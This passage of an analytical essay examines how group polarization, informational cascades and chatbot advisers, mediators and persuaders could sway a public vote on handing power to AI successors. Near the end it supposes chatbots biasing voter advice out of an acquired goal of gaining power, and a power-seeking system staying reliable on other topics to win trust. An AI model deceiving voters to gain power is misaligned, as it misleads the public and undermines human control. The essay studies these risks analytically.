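Social comparison could explain both the rule and these exceptions. People who want approval move towards what those around them admire, which is usually, but not always, the side the group already favours. Most people admire generosity even if they keep the money, and many Finns may regard tolerance as respectable even if they oppose immigration. On AI succession, most groups would probably admire loyalty to humanity, while some circles in San Francisco might admire open-mindedness about machine minds.

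Conversation doesn't always strengthen shared biases about facts either. *Are Biases Contagious?* (Grunewald, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment on motivated beliefs, which people hold because they would like them to be true. Communication weakened these beliefs even among people who had the same bias.

### Company, rules and moderators

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment that varied whether people held discussions in one-sided or two-sided groups. It scored each participant's extremity from 0 to 3, based on their distance from the midpoint of a seven-point scale. In one-sided groups, average extremity rose from 2.08 to 2.39 during discussion, an increase of about a tenth of the possible range. In two-sided groups it went from 1.92 to 1.96, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The self-reflection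 exercise that the experiment was testing made no clear difference to either result.

The other experiment varied the rules of discussion but not the mix of opinion in the groups. In 2014, Lindell and colleagues asked 187 Finnish-speaking Finns to discuss the status of the Swedish language in Finland for two hours in like-minded groups. All the participants received the same neutral briefing. Half the groups had discussion rules and a moderator who enforced them, while the other half talked freely.

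| Starting view of Swedish | Discussion | Average before (0–14) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against | Rules and moderator | 4.15 | +0.32 |
| Against | Free | 4.15 | −0.25 |
| In favour | Rules and moderator | 10.24 | −0.03 |
| In favour | Free | 10.18 | +0.37 |

*Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (Strandberg and colleagues, 2019) reports that groups that talked freely became more extreme on both sides, by 0.31 points on average, while groups with rules and a moderator became more moderate by 0.16. The difference is only about half a point on a 14-point scale, and the researchers used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance.

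Sunstein knew in 1999 that the groups in Fishkin's deliberative polls did not systematically polarize, and he credited the materials that organisers gave them. In the Finnish experiment every group had a briefing, but the groups that talked freely still polarized. Sending a balanced leaflet to every household would therefore probably not be enough to prevent polarization before a vote. The experiment can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the moderator.

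The wider literature is divided. A review by Caluwaerts and colleagues, *Deliberation and polarization* (2023), covers 80 studies published between 1966 and 2022, from short classroom discussions to citizens' assemblies lasting several weekends. Of the 67 that found an effect, 29 found that discussion increased polarization and 31 found that it decreased polarization. The results vary with design, and the remaining studies in each row of the table below were inconclusive.

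| Design | Studies | More polarization | Less polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups | 11 | 64% | 27% |
| Mixed groups | 42 | 26% | 55% |
| With a facilitator | 46 | 24% | 52% |
| Without a facilitator | 25 | 56% | 16% |
| Face to face | 51 | 31% | 41% |
| Online | 14 | 43% | 36% |

The review's overall tie arises partly because it includes studies of how people feel about the other side, and discussion usually improved those feelings. Among the 53 studies of opinions, polarization rose in 42 percent and fell in 34 percent. Not all of these measure group polarization, since some define polarization as a widening gap between two camps. Counting studies also gives a classroom exercise the same weight as a national event.

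About 59 percent of the political science studies found that discussion reduced polarization, compared with 16 percent of those in social psychology. Caluwaerts and colleagues suggest that researchers in each field may tend to publish what they expect to find, or that political scientists may see less polarization because they use moderators, briefings and mixed groups. The two experiments above support the second explanation but don't rule out the first.

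The Colorado experiment put like-minded people together, gave them little time and pressed them to agree, all of which favour polarization. Schkade and colleagues expected real deliberations to repeat their result only if organisers took no precautions. In a national campaign, moderators would run the televised debates, but nobody would moderate the conversations at work or in group chats, where people would do much of their talking.

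### From separate groups to a national count

Strong polarization in separate groups need not change a national result. If the Colorado cities had been the same size, their combined average would have moved only from about 5.8 to 5.4, because the liberals' shift offset part of the conservatives'. A yes-or-no vote is even less sensitive. If everyone in a group starts on the same side, the group can become far more extreme without changing any votes, because someone who becomes more certain of voting no still casts one "no" vote.

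Votes change when the minority in a mixed group gives way to the majority. Suppose 60 percent of a country leans towards "no" and people talk in random groups of nine. In the most extreme case, every member votes with their group's initial majority. "No" starts with a majority in 73 percent of these groups, so the national "no" vote rises from 60 to 73 percent. Most groups start with the same lean, so their shifts add up instead of cancelling.

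The winner is the same as before, but it can change if one side's supporters live close together. Suppose that before discussion, eight of the nine members favour the plan in 40 percent of the groups, and four of the nine favour it in the other 60 percent. About 62 percent of the country favours the plan. If every group adopts its majority's view after discussion, 60 percent of the country votes against it.

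Most people seem to lean against AI succession, though there are a few clusters of supporters. Most Americans in the Blue Rose poll rejected an AI-run world even after hearing the industry's hopeful scenarios, so they don't seem to oppose it only because they expect it to go badly. The poll covered only one country and did not describe a specific plan, so opposition could be weaker or stronger in an actual vote.

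A strong lean in the population limits what mixing people with different views can achieve. If 90 percent of a country opposed a plan, about 43 percent of randomly formed groups of eight would contain no supporters. Organisers could seat more supporters than chance would, but they would have to decide how many. Sunstein pointed out that nobody can say what range of views a group should contain without first making some judgment about the question itself.

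Support for "no" among the voters in the previous section averages 5.5 out of 10, which gives "no" about 60 percent of the vote. If discussion raised that average by 0.8 points, roughly the average shift in the Colorado groups, "no" would get 74 percent. Polarization probably wouldn't move the vote much further than that, because much of the electorate would talk in groups with mixed views.

The larger margin makes a "no" result harder to overturn, whether or not it is correct. If "no" is correct, this helps. The flawed briefing in the earlier example, which lowered every rating by one point, was enough to defeat "no" before, but after polarization 56 percent still vote no. If "no" is wrong, the larger margin does harm. Sound evidence for the plan that moved everyone by one point would have produced the correct result before the discussion, but it no longer does. The size of the majority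 would also mislead observers, because 74 percent looks like stronger evidence than 60 percent, although the extra votes may reflect only the original lean.

Polarization towards "no" is less dangerous than polarization towards "yes", because people could vote again after a "no". A mistaken "no" would still do harm, which could last for generations if each new debate hardened the same view. But the lean could also reverse, for example after people had lived comfortably with capable AI systems for 20 years. Suppose 60 percent then leaned towards "yes", and the law required a two-thirds majority for an irreversible handover. The same 0.8-point shift would raise the "yes" vote to 74 percent, enough to approve the handover, even if nobody had learned anything new about the successors.

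## When people copy one another's choices

People can influence one another without talking, by letting others see what they have chosen. A voter who learns that most of her neighbours reject AI succession may reasonably suspect that they know something she doesn't. But if everyone reasons this way, a whole electorate can rely on the evidence of two or three people. In such an informational cascade, people rationally ignore their own evidence and copy those who chose before them.

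### A cascade, person by person

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the standard model. People choose one after another between two options that are equally likely to be correct at the start. Each person has one private piece of evidence, called a signal, which favours the correct option with probability p, independently of everyone else's. She sees all the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. If the options look equally good to her, she tosses a coin.

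Suppose p is 0.6 and people announce in turn how they will vote on a succession plan.

1. Ana has only her own signal, so she announces whatever it favours. Say it favours "no".
2. Ben can work out Ana's signal from her announcement. If his own also favours "no", he says "no". If it favours "yes", the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin. Say he announces "no".
3. Carla knows that Ana's signal favoured "no" and that Ben's probably did. Together their announcements put the odds at 12 to 7 in favour of "no". If Carla's own signal favours "yes", it lowers the odds only to 8 to 7, so she says "no" whatever her signal is.
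4. Dev realises that Carla would have said "no" in any case, so he learns nothing from her. He is in the same position as she was, and he says "no" too, as does everyone after him.

If Ana and Ben had disagreed, their signals would have cancelled out and Carla would have started afresh, as if she were first. The first two people both choose correctly with probability p(p + 1)/2, or 0.48, and both choose wrongly with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2, or 0.28. Otherwise the process begins again with the next pair. The probability that the crowd eventually settles on the correct option is therefore 0.48/(0.48 + 0.28), or in general

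P(correct cascade) = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)) ≈ 0.63 for p = 0.6

After ten people, the probability that no cascade has started is below 0.1 percent. Once one starts, additional people don't change the outcome, so a group of ten million is right about as often as a group of ten. Three people voting independently would do slightly better, at 64.8 percent, and 101 would be right 98 percent of the time. Even if the evidence improves so that each signal is right 75 percent of the time, about 19 percent of cases still end in the wrong cascade.

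The order of speaking also matters. If the best-informed person speaks first, everyone else copies her and nobody else's evidence has any effect. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that it may be better for the best-informed people to speak last, because they are the most likely to trust their own evidence and break a mistaken cascade. They add that this order is unlikely to arise by itself.

### Why cascades are fragile

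If a million people follow Ana and Ben, their choices add no evidence to what those two revealed. The odds in favour of "no" are still 12 to 7, or 63 percent. Suppose someone now publishes a report that favours "yes" and is exactly as reliable as one person's signal. The odds fall to 8 to 7, and the next person's own signal is again strong enough to decide her choice. One modest report can therefore break a cascade that millions have joined, whereas conformity based on fear of disapproval usually becomes harder to break as more people conform.

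Occasional public evidence can make a large difference. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider a sequence of 1,000 people whose signals are right 75 percent of the time. The probability of ending in the correct cascade rises from 0.81 to 0.86 if one public signal appears on average during the sequence, and to 0.98 if ten do. But a weak report published before anyone has chosen can make the first choices less informative, which leaves some later people worse off than if there had been no report.

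Sharing reasons can break a cascade too. When Carla announces "no", nobody learns that her own signal favoured "yes". If she says so, later people can use her signal as well as their own, and enough contrary signals from them will reverse the crowd's choice. If 101 people all revealed their signals and chose the option that most signals favoured, they would be right 98 percent of the time.

That calculation assumes that people give other people's evidence its proper weight. *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this. Participants worked in pairs. Each gathered relevant information and could share it with their partner before making a private decision. They responded much less to information their partner had found than to equally relevant information they had found themselves. This happened even when the experimenter passed the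 information on perfectly or participants saw their partner's information with their own eyes. Getting people to state their reasons would therefore recover only part of the information lost in a cascade.

### Cascades in the laboratory

In 1997 Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model by asking people to guess which of two urns an experimenter was using. Both urns held the same two kinds of ball, but one kind made up two thirds of the first urn and the other kind made up two thirds of the second. Each participant privately saw one ball drawn from the chosen urn and then announced a guess to the others. Correct guesses earned money. A cascade usually formed when the early guesses favoured one urn strongly enough to make it rational.

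Later work suggests that people join cascades less readily than the theory predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 such experiments. When participants would have done best to follow others against their own signal, they earned only 53 percent of what they could have, barely more than by guessing at random. On average they abandoned their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although they should have done so whenever it was more likely wrong than right.

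*Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, 2012) reanalysed mostly the same data, covering 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the actual draws, but participants knew the true accuracy. With the true figures, people followed others in 60 percent of the cases where they should have, compared with 44 percent in Weizsäcker's analysis, and earned 87 percent of the best possible payoff in those cases. They followed their own signal in 92 percent of the cases where that was best. The bias towards one's own evidence remains, but it is smaller and less costly than it first seemed.

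This bias can make the crowd more accurate. Suppose everyone in the earlier example needs odds of 2 to 1 before abandoning her own signal, and the others know this. People then keep revealing their signals until one option leads by three, and the cascade is right 77 percent of the time instead of 63. Sticking with her own signal makes each person slightly more likely to be wrong, but it gives those who come later more evidence. Real crowds are therefore probably somewhat more reliable than those in the model, although still far less reliable than the same number of independent voters.

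### Estimating a number

In much of the experimental work on social influence, people estimate a quantity instead of choosing an option. In an influential 2011 study of this kind by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, 144 people answered factual questions and could revise their answers after seeing other people's. The answers became less diverse, but the collective estimate didn't become more accurate.

Whether this counts as harm depends on what one measures. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, set out the relevant identity, in which errors are squared and diversity is the variance of the estimates:

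error of the group's average = average individual error − diversity

For example, suppose the successors would break 100 of every 1,000 promises, and three people guess 80, 100 and 150. The average guess is 110, so the group's squared error is 100. The average individual squared error is about 967 and diversity is about 867. If everyone adopts the average, diversity falls to zero and individual error falls to 100, so the group is as accurate as before. Lower diversity does no harm if individual error falls just as much. In a published reply to Lorenz and colleagues, Farrell pointed out that individuals in their study had benefited from seeing other people's answers.

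The group's average can also improve. Suppose the person who guessed 100 is sure of her answer and keeps it, while the others move halfway to the average. The guesses become 95, 100 and 130, and their average falls from 110 to about 108. But if the person who guessed 150 is famous and the other two move halfway to her guess, the average rises to 130. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found both patterns in 2017. In networks where nobody was central, exchanging estimates made the group's average more accurate, because people who started closer to the truth tended to revise less. In networks with one central person, the average tended to follow that person's estimate, which often made it less accurate.

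According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, when people start with a shared bias, seeing one another's answers makes them cluster more tightly around the biased value. They then seem to agree, but their answer may be far from the truth.

### Choosing between yes and no

A ballot on AI succession wouldn't let voters move partway toward one another's positions. Someone who sees that 60 percent of others favour "no" can only keep her vote or switch. Those in the majority have little reason to switch, so the majority tends to grow whether or not it is right. Becker and colleagues call this the crowd classification problem.

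They show that a group's votes can get worse while its estimates get better. In their illustration, a team can buy a database for $100,000 or build one for less, but its members don't know what building would cost. At first their average estimate of that cost is $132,500, and 60 percent vote to buy. After discussion the average falls to $120,000, which is closer to the truth, but 80 percent now vote to buy. Members with very high estimates have lowered them, but not below $100,000, so they still vote to buy. Others whose estimates were just under $100,000 have raised them above it and switched their votes to buying.

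When people see only one another's votes and all have equal influence, Becker and colleagues prove that the initial majority is more likely to grow than to shrink. Prominent people can reverse this. If a share Π of the group holds the majority view, it keeps its advantage as long as

Π / (1 − Π) > R

where R is the average influence of someone in the minority divided by that of someone in the majority. If 60 percent of voters oppose a succession plan, its supporters need to be more than 1.5 times as influential on average to turn the tide. A few celebrities with enormous audiences could achieve that.

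Becker and colleagues find, as predicted, in a new experiment and in data from three earlier ones, that groups that start out mostly wrong become more wrong, while their growing majority makes them look more confident. They conclude that groups that have to vote are most accurate when their members judge independently. This conclusion is too strong for a simple majority vote because, as with group polarization, a larger majority for the same side usually doesn't change the result.

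Copying does more harm if it can change which side leads. Yang and Grenier, in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, model when this happens. Someone who sees a share x of others choosing the correct option chooses it herself with probability

(1 − w) × I + w × S(x), where S(x) = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²)

Here I is the probability that she would be right on her own, and w is the weight she gives to other people's choices. The function S exaggerates majorities, so 60 percent support from others influences her as if it were 69 percent.

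Suppose I is 0.6. With w at 0.5, the share of correct choices settles at 75 percent. With w at 0.8, it settles at 91 percent if it begins above about 47 percent, and at 14 percent if it begins below that. A large electorate whose members first judge alone would begin near 60 percent and end at 91 percent. A small group could begin below 47 percent by chance and end up mostly wrong. The wrong outcome is also more common when people choose one after another, because a few early mistakes can mislead everyone who follows. Yang and Grenier reanalysed data from four published experiments, using questions that people answered correctly 40 to 60 percent of the time on their own, and found signs of this split in some of the data.

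The split explains why Frey and van de Rijt reported in 2021 that social influence made individuals more accurate but majorities less accurate. Suppose 80 of 100 groups settle at 91 percent correct and 20 settle at 14 percent. The average person is then right about 76 percent of the time, up from 60. But the majority is right in only 80 groups, whereas almost all large groups of independent voters would have had a correct majority.

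### Committed leaders and well-connected voters

In the model by Braha and de Aguiar described earlier, uninformed voters copy both one another and a few committed leaders. When three of the five leaders were right, copying one another lowered the chance that the majority was right from near certainty to about 69 percent.

Braha and de Aguiar prove that this loss is general. Whenever the leaders lean towards the correct option and voters copy others' choices more often than they choose the opposite, interaction among voters makes the majority less accurate than it would be if each voter responded only to the leaders. The majority is still more accurate than a single voter, so comparing only those two would not reveal the loss.

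The result reverses if most leaders are wrong, so the model gives no reason to fear conversation among voters in that case. If two of five leaders were right, voters who listened only to leaders would almost certainly choose wrongly, but voters who also copied one another would choose correctly 31 percent of the time. Copying makes the vote vary more around its average, so the side that would otherwise have won loses more often.

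The number of leaders matters more than the number of voters. If 30 of 50 leaders are right, the split is the same as before, but the correlation between two voters falls from 1/6 to 1/51 and majority accuracy rises from 0.69 to about 0.92. A debate on AI succession would therefore benefit from many advocates who reached their views separately, because fifty advocates who all repeat one laboratory's findings would be closer to a single leader.

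Braha and de Aguiar simulated 501 voters with about eight contacts each. Networks with hubs, meaning a few people with very many contacts, produced less accurate majorities than networks with random links. People come across a hub's opinion more often than anyone else's, so they copy it more often. This makes the hub a kind of secondary leader, even though hubs in this model know no more than other voters and have copied their own opinions from someone else. Voters arranged in a ring, each linked only to the four nearest people on either side, did better than those with random links. So did a ring with 1 percent of its links replaced by random ones, but this advantage shrank as the share rose to 20 percent. When contacts are mostly local, a mistake takes longer to spread, so the effective number of votes stays higher.

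Social media resembles the network with hubs more than the ring. But the model leaves out that some real hubs are well connected because they are well informed. A journalist who investigates how the successors behave and reports the findings to millions adds evidence that no voter in the model could supply.

### Published polls and a long campaign

Suppose a vote on AI succession follows a year-long campaign, and everyone votes in secret on the same day. Nobody can copy earlier votes, but polls and public endorsements show how other people intend to vote. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that in their model, a cascade can start even if people know only a running count of how many more have accepted than rejected. A poll provides similar information.

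They also cite research by Larry Bartels on US presidential nominations, in which favourable poll results led people to rate a candidate more warmly. Tactical voting can't explain this, since it gives people a reason to vote for a likely winner but not to like him more. Jimmy Carter, then little known, gained momentum in 1976 by winning early support in Iowa. Several southern states later moved their primaries to the same day, partly to avoid the effects of voting in sequence.

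Copying a poll can be wise. If a poll surveys 1,000 people who have judged independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, the majority is almost certain to be right. A voter who knows this should trust the poll over her own opinion. The cascade in the first example went wrong because people started copying after only two choices, whereas this poll reports 1,000 choices at once.

Later polls are less informative because some respondents have copied the choices reported in earlier ones. In Yang and Grenier's model, if people gave others' choices half the weight in their decisions, a 60 percent majority would grow to 75 percent, whether it was right or wrong, without anyone learning anything new.

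The first poll can also be misleading. Its respondents may have seen the same viral video of an AI system pleading for its freedom, or supporters of the plan may be more willing to answer pollsters. The poll then becomes a shared cue for voters. If those who ignore it each have a 0.6 chance of being right, a wrong cue decides the result when more than one sixth of voters follow it.

Moral disagreement offers some protection against cascades. In the basic cascade model, the same choice is right for everyone, so one person's choice is always evidence about what others should choose. In a vote on AI succession, a neighbour might say "yes" because she thinks promises to humans don't matter, and someone who disagrees with her about that has less reason to copy her. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect cascades to start later and less often when people's interests differ, but they warn that people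 who don't know one another's values may copy a choice that is wrong for them. A poll that reports only "yes" and "no" doesn't show those values.

Prominent advocates make matters worse if they speak early. A scientist who endorses the plan on the first day may be better informed than anyone else, but if others follow her at once, the public never learns what those others knew. She does less harm if she explains her evidence, since others can then check it and add their own. But most people usually hear only who endorsed the plan, and voters may get the same summary of the endorsements from the same few chatbots.

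Organised deliberation differs from such a campaign in the ways that matter most in these models. A deliberative poll has no running tally and no national hubs, and participants spend most of their time discussing reasons. It would therefore be a mistake to cite cascade experiments as evidence that deliberation makes people copy one another, or deliberative polls as evidence that a campaign wouldn't. If a country held both, voters would see opinion polls as well as the arguments. Mini-publics would have the same problem if their members had followed months of polling before they arrived, and a secret first ballot would not undo that influence.

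Cascades are fragile, so a single good report during the campaign can send people back to their own evidence. This offers the least protection against a surge towards "yes" in the final week, when researchers may not have time to produce such a report before the vote. If voters then approved an irreversible handover, evidence that would have broken the cascade a week later would come too late to change the result.

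## AI systems as advisers and moderators in the debate

A voter who wanted to check a poll or an endorsement could ask a chatbot. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about four in ten American adults search for information with chatbots and 13 percent get news from them. A smaller share, 8 percent, said in October that they were using chatbots to learn about the midterm elections, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 11 percent got information about the government from a chatbot every day, but only 7 percent had much trust in it, the lowest share for any source in the survey.

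A few chatbot models answer a great many people, so a flaw in one model can affect millions of votes. In a vote on AI succession, the chatbots advising voters are also the kind of system whose future the vote would decide.

The American figure of 8 percent is well below the one-sixth share at which a wrong cue decided the result in the earlier example, but the British figure may not be. The newsletter Anchor Change reports that one in five UK adults had used AI to find election information, though not everyone who consults a chatbot follows its advice. Anchor Change also reports that when the think tank Demos asked AI services about three Scottish constituencies, 34 percent of its questions produced misinformation, including invented scandals. Some voters ask chatbots whom to vote for. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a woman torn over a mayoral primary who asked Anthropic's Claude,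 which recommended the incumbent.

### Mediators and facilitators

Organisers can also use AI to run the discussion itself. The best-known example is a mediator that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested with 5,734 participants. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* explains how it works:

1. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
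2. One language model drafts many statements of the group's common ground, and another predicts how each member would rank them.
3. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning statements.
4. Members choose one and criticise it, and the system drafts a revised version.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Groups also ended up less divided, which didn't happen when people only shared their opinions. But these results concern agreement, and a group can agree on something false. A statement about the AI successors that everyone can accept may leave out an awkward test result that only one member knows.

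*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI facilitation on a task with a known correct answer. It gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task, in which members had to pool what each of them knew to identify the best of three job candidates. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and stepped in when it judged that this would help, by summarising the discussion, prompting quiet members or arguing against an early consensus. It had not been told which candidate was best. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5 percent of the groups with a facilitator and 32.6 percent of those without. Whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately made no difference to accuracy.

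Some of this gain may not carry over to a majority vote. Facilitated groups were much more likely to be unanimous, and the experiment counted a group as correct only if every member was. If two members had already found the right candidate and the AI helped persuade the third, the group's score improved, but a majority vote would have been right anyway.

The AI helped people share evidence, at least when it addressed the whole group. Members of those groups revealed 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI, so most of the private evidence still never came up. Participants could also settle the choice by counting each candidate's top ratings, a method that has no equivalent in a debate about machine consciousness.

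Participants' impressions are a poor measure of whether a facilitator helps. In a charity allocation task, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) found that people felt about equally satisfied and equally heard with and without a facilitator.

If one model moderated thousands of groups, its tendencies would affect all of them. If it regularly left technical objections out of its summaries, it would do so in every group, even though the groups never met. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* similarly warns that a mediator could "cook the books" by silencing minority views.

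### Persuasion and accuracy

Campaigns can instruct chatbots to change people's minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved people 9.4 points on a 100-point scale towards the position the model argued for. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

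In the earlier example, 60 percent vote no. If every voter talked to a chatbot that argued for succession, and each moved toward yes by 9.4 percent of the scale, the "no" vote would fall to about 41 percent. A month later, with 40 percent of the effect left, it would be back at about 52 percent. To reverse the result immediately, the chatbot would have to reach slightly more than half the electorate. That is far more people than now ask chatbots about elections, but a campaign could bring the chatbot to voters.

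Greater persuasion also came with lower accuracy. The most effective instruction told models to offer facts and evidence, but under it the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent for one version of GPT-4o. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30 percent of claims inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

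In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. On college tuition for illegal immigrants, talking to a chatbot raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The comparison somewhat favors the chatbots because the video lasted a minute at most. Telling the models to rely on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less persuasive, so the most persuasive chatbot isn't necessarily the one that makes the most claims.

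If both sides used equally good chatbots, some of the effects would cancel out, but uneven errors would not. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in a commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that the models were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions. According to Nature Asia (2025), they warn that such imbalances can persist even when models are told to be truthful. If models had more information about the case for one side of a succession vote, their mistakes would similarly push voters in one direction.

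Talking with an AI can move people toward false beliefs as well as away from them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. In the first experiment, which used a model with nearly all its safeguards removed, arguing for a theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. In a later experiment with an ordinary model, an instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the increase to 4.6 points but left the decrease at 11. Correcting the false claims afterwards lowered belief by more than the conversation had raised it.

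The instruction worked because the model could usually identify false claims. The instruction would offer less protection in a debate on AI succession. If researchers wrongly believed that a test could detect consciousness, a chatbot could follow its instructions and still repeat their mistake.

### Whether several chatbots give independent advice

Consulting several models may not protect a voter from one model's mistakes, because different models often make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random guessing. Some overlap is natural, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. More worryingly, the mistakes of more accurate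 models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to predict the answers to 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent advisers. The correlation probably overstates their shared bias, because Spiro defines an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome. By that definition, the errors of two forecasters who answered "50 percent" every time would have a correlation of 1 just because both knew nothing. But the questions were at least partly predictable, since the combined forecast of people on the website Metaculus was much more accurate than the models' forecasts.

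Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of a model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) helps explain why. In that study, the errors of a model's copies were nearly independent apart from the average error they shared on each question. Averaging their answers removes the independent errors but not the shared one.

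Suppose that three chatbots each have a 0.7 chance of being right and that 10 percent of voters follow each one. The other 70 percent vote independently, each with a 0.6 chance of being right. If two chatbots are wrong, 52 percent of the electorate still votes correctly, so the majority fails only if all three are wrong. The middle row of the table assumes that the chatbots share a single answer 77 percent of the time and otherwise err independently.

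| How the chatbots err | Chance that all three are wrong | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 3% | 97% |
| With a correlation of 0.77 | 24% | 76% |
| Always together | 30% | 70% |

A voter who asked all three advisers and followed their majority would be right 78 percent of the time if they erred independently, but only 72 percent of the time in the middle case. The advisers would also be likely to agree, and she might take their agreement for confirmation.

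### Whether users come to think alike

People tend to move towards a chatbot's view. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found more agreement with the AI on factual questions than on matters of opinion, although in 19.3 percent of cases people moved away from the AI's view. The influence can spread beyond the user. In an experiment with 83 participants, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots with opinions changed both people's views and how they later talked with others.

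It is less clear whether this makes a whole population's views more alike. Spiro examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared. The human forecasts moved in the direction the models would have predicted, but after accounting for movement towards the truth, Spiro found no clear sign of AI influence. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled. The study measured their combined forecast, so it can't show whether individuals came to agree more.

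Flattering chatbots could keep opinion from becoming uniform by telling both supporters and opponents of succession that they are right. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a finding that such chatbots endorse users' views almost 50 percent more often than other people do. But most Americans seem to start out opposed to succession, so flattery would mostly reinforce that opposition, much as talking with like-minded friends does.

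### Advisers with a stake in the result

People would expect a human adviser who stood to gain from a "yes" vote to declare that interest. A chatbot might favour succession because it had acquired a goal of gaining power, or because its developer would profit. It might also oppose succession because its developer had trained it to, whatever the merits of the plan. Either bias could affect its advice to everyone who used the model.

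Developers can try to shape how models answer questions about AI succession. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on how well models follow written rules of behaviour, includes sample answers to the question of whether AI should make important decisions instead of humans. The answer marked bad endorses replacing human decision-making in most important domains, while the preferred one keeps humans in control. These samples illustrate what a rule might require, but they don't measure what models tell voters. It is hard to find published measurements of how current models answer when people ask whether AI should replace humans, so we can't assume the models lean either way.

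Telling voters about possible bias would help a little. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a warning about political bias made a conversation with ChatGPT 28 percent less persuasive. If a warning had the same effect in the earlier example, "no" would get about 46 percent of the vote instead of 41 and would still lose. A warning could also lead people to discount accurate information from a chatbot.

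### When the advice is worth the correlation

A shared cue that decides the result of a vote, such as a chatbot's verdict, improves the vote only if it is more accurate than the majority would have been without it.

That standard is lower than it sounds, because real voters don't have millions of independent pieces of evidence. In the pooling model described earlier, an electorate with five sources can be right at most 87 percent of the time. A chatbot that was right 80 percent of the time could lower the accuracy of an electorate that used those sources well. But if a viral video had misled most voters, so that the majority would be right only 30 percent of the time, the same chatbot would greatly improve the electorate's accuracy.

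An AI that helps people share and check evidence has a better chance of raising competence without making everyone follow one opinion. The facilitator in the hiring experiment improved decisions without knowing the answer. Chatbots could likewise explain the succession plan or find the strongest objection to a voter's view, but their answers could contain errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without internet access. The best model answered 90.5 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness on written answers, and only about half the laws and rulings that the models cited were correct. Voters usually ask for written answers, and many wouldn't check the citations.

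Legal experts could at least grade those answers. No one knows whether the successors would be conscious or would keep their promises once in power, so no one can measure the accuracy of a chatbot's verdict on the plan. A good record on other subjects wouldn't show that the verdict is right, because a system seeking the power the plan offers would have good reason to be reliable about everything else.

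## What changes when evidence is scarce and experts are few

Neither human experts nor chatbots can prove their verdicts on AI succession. There is little evidence about how the successors would behave once in power, most voters know only part of that evidence, and we may never find out who was right. Discussion affects each of these problems differently.

### Three kinds of scarcity

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance. It gives the example of a die with a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides you haven't seen. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and you can't narrow that range without looking at more sides.

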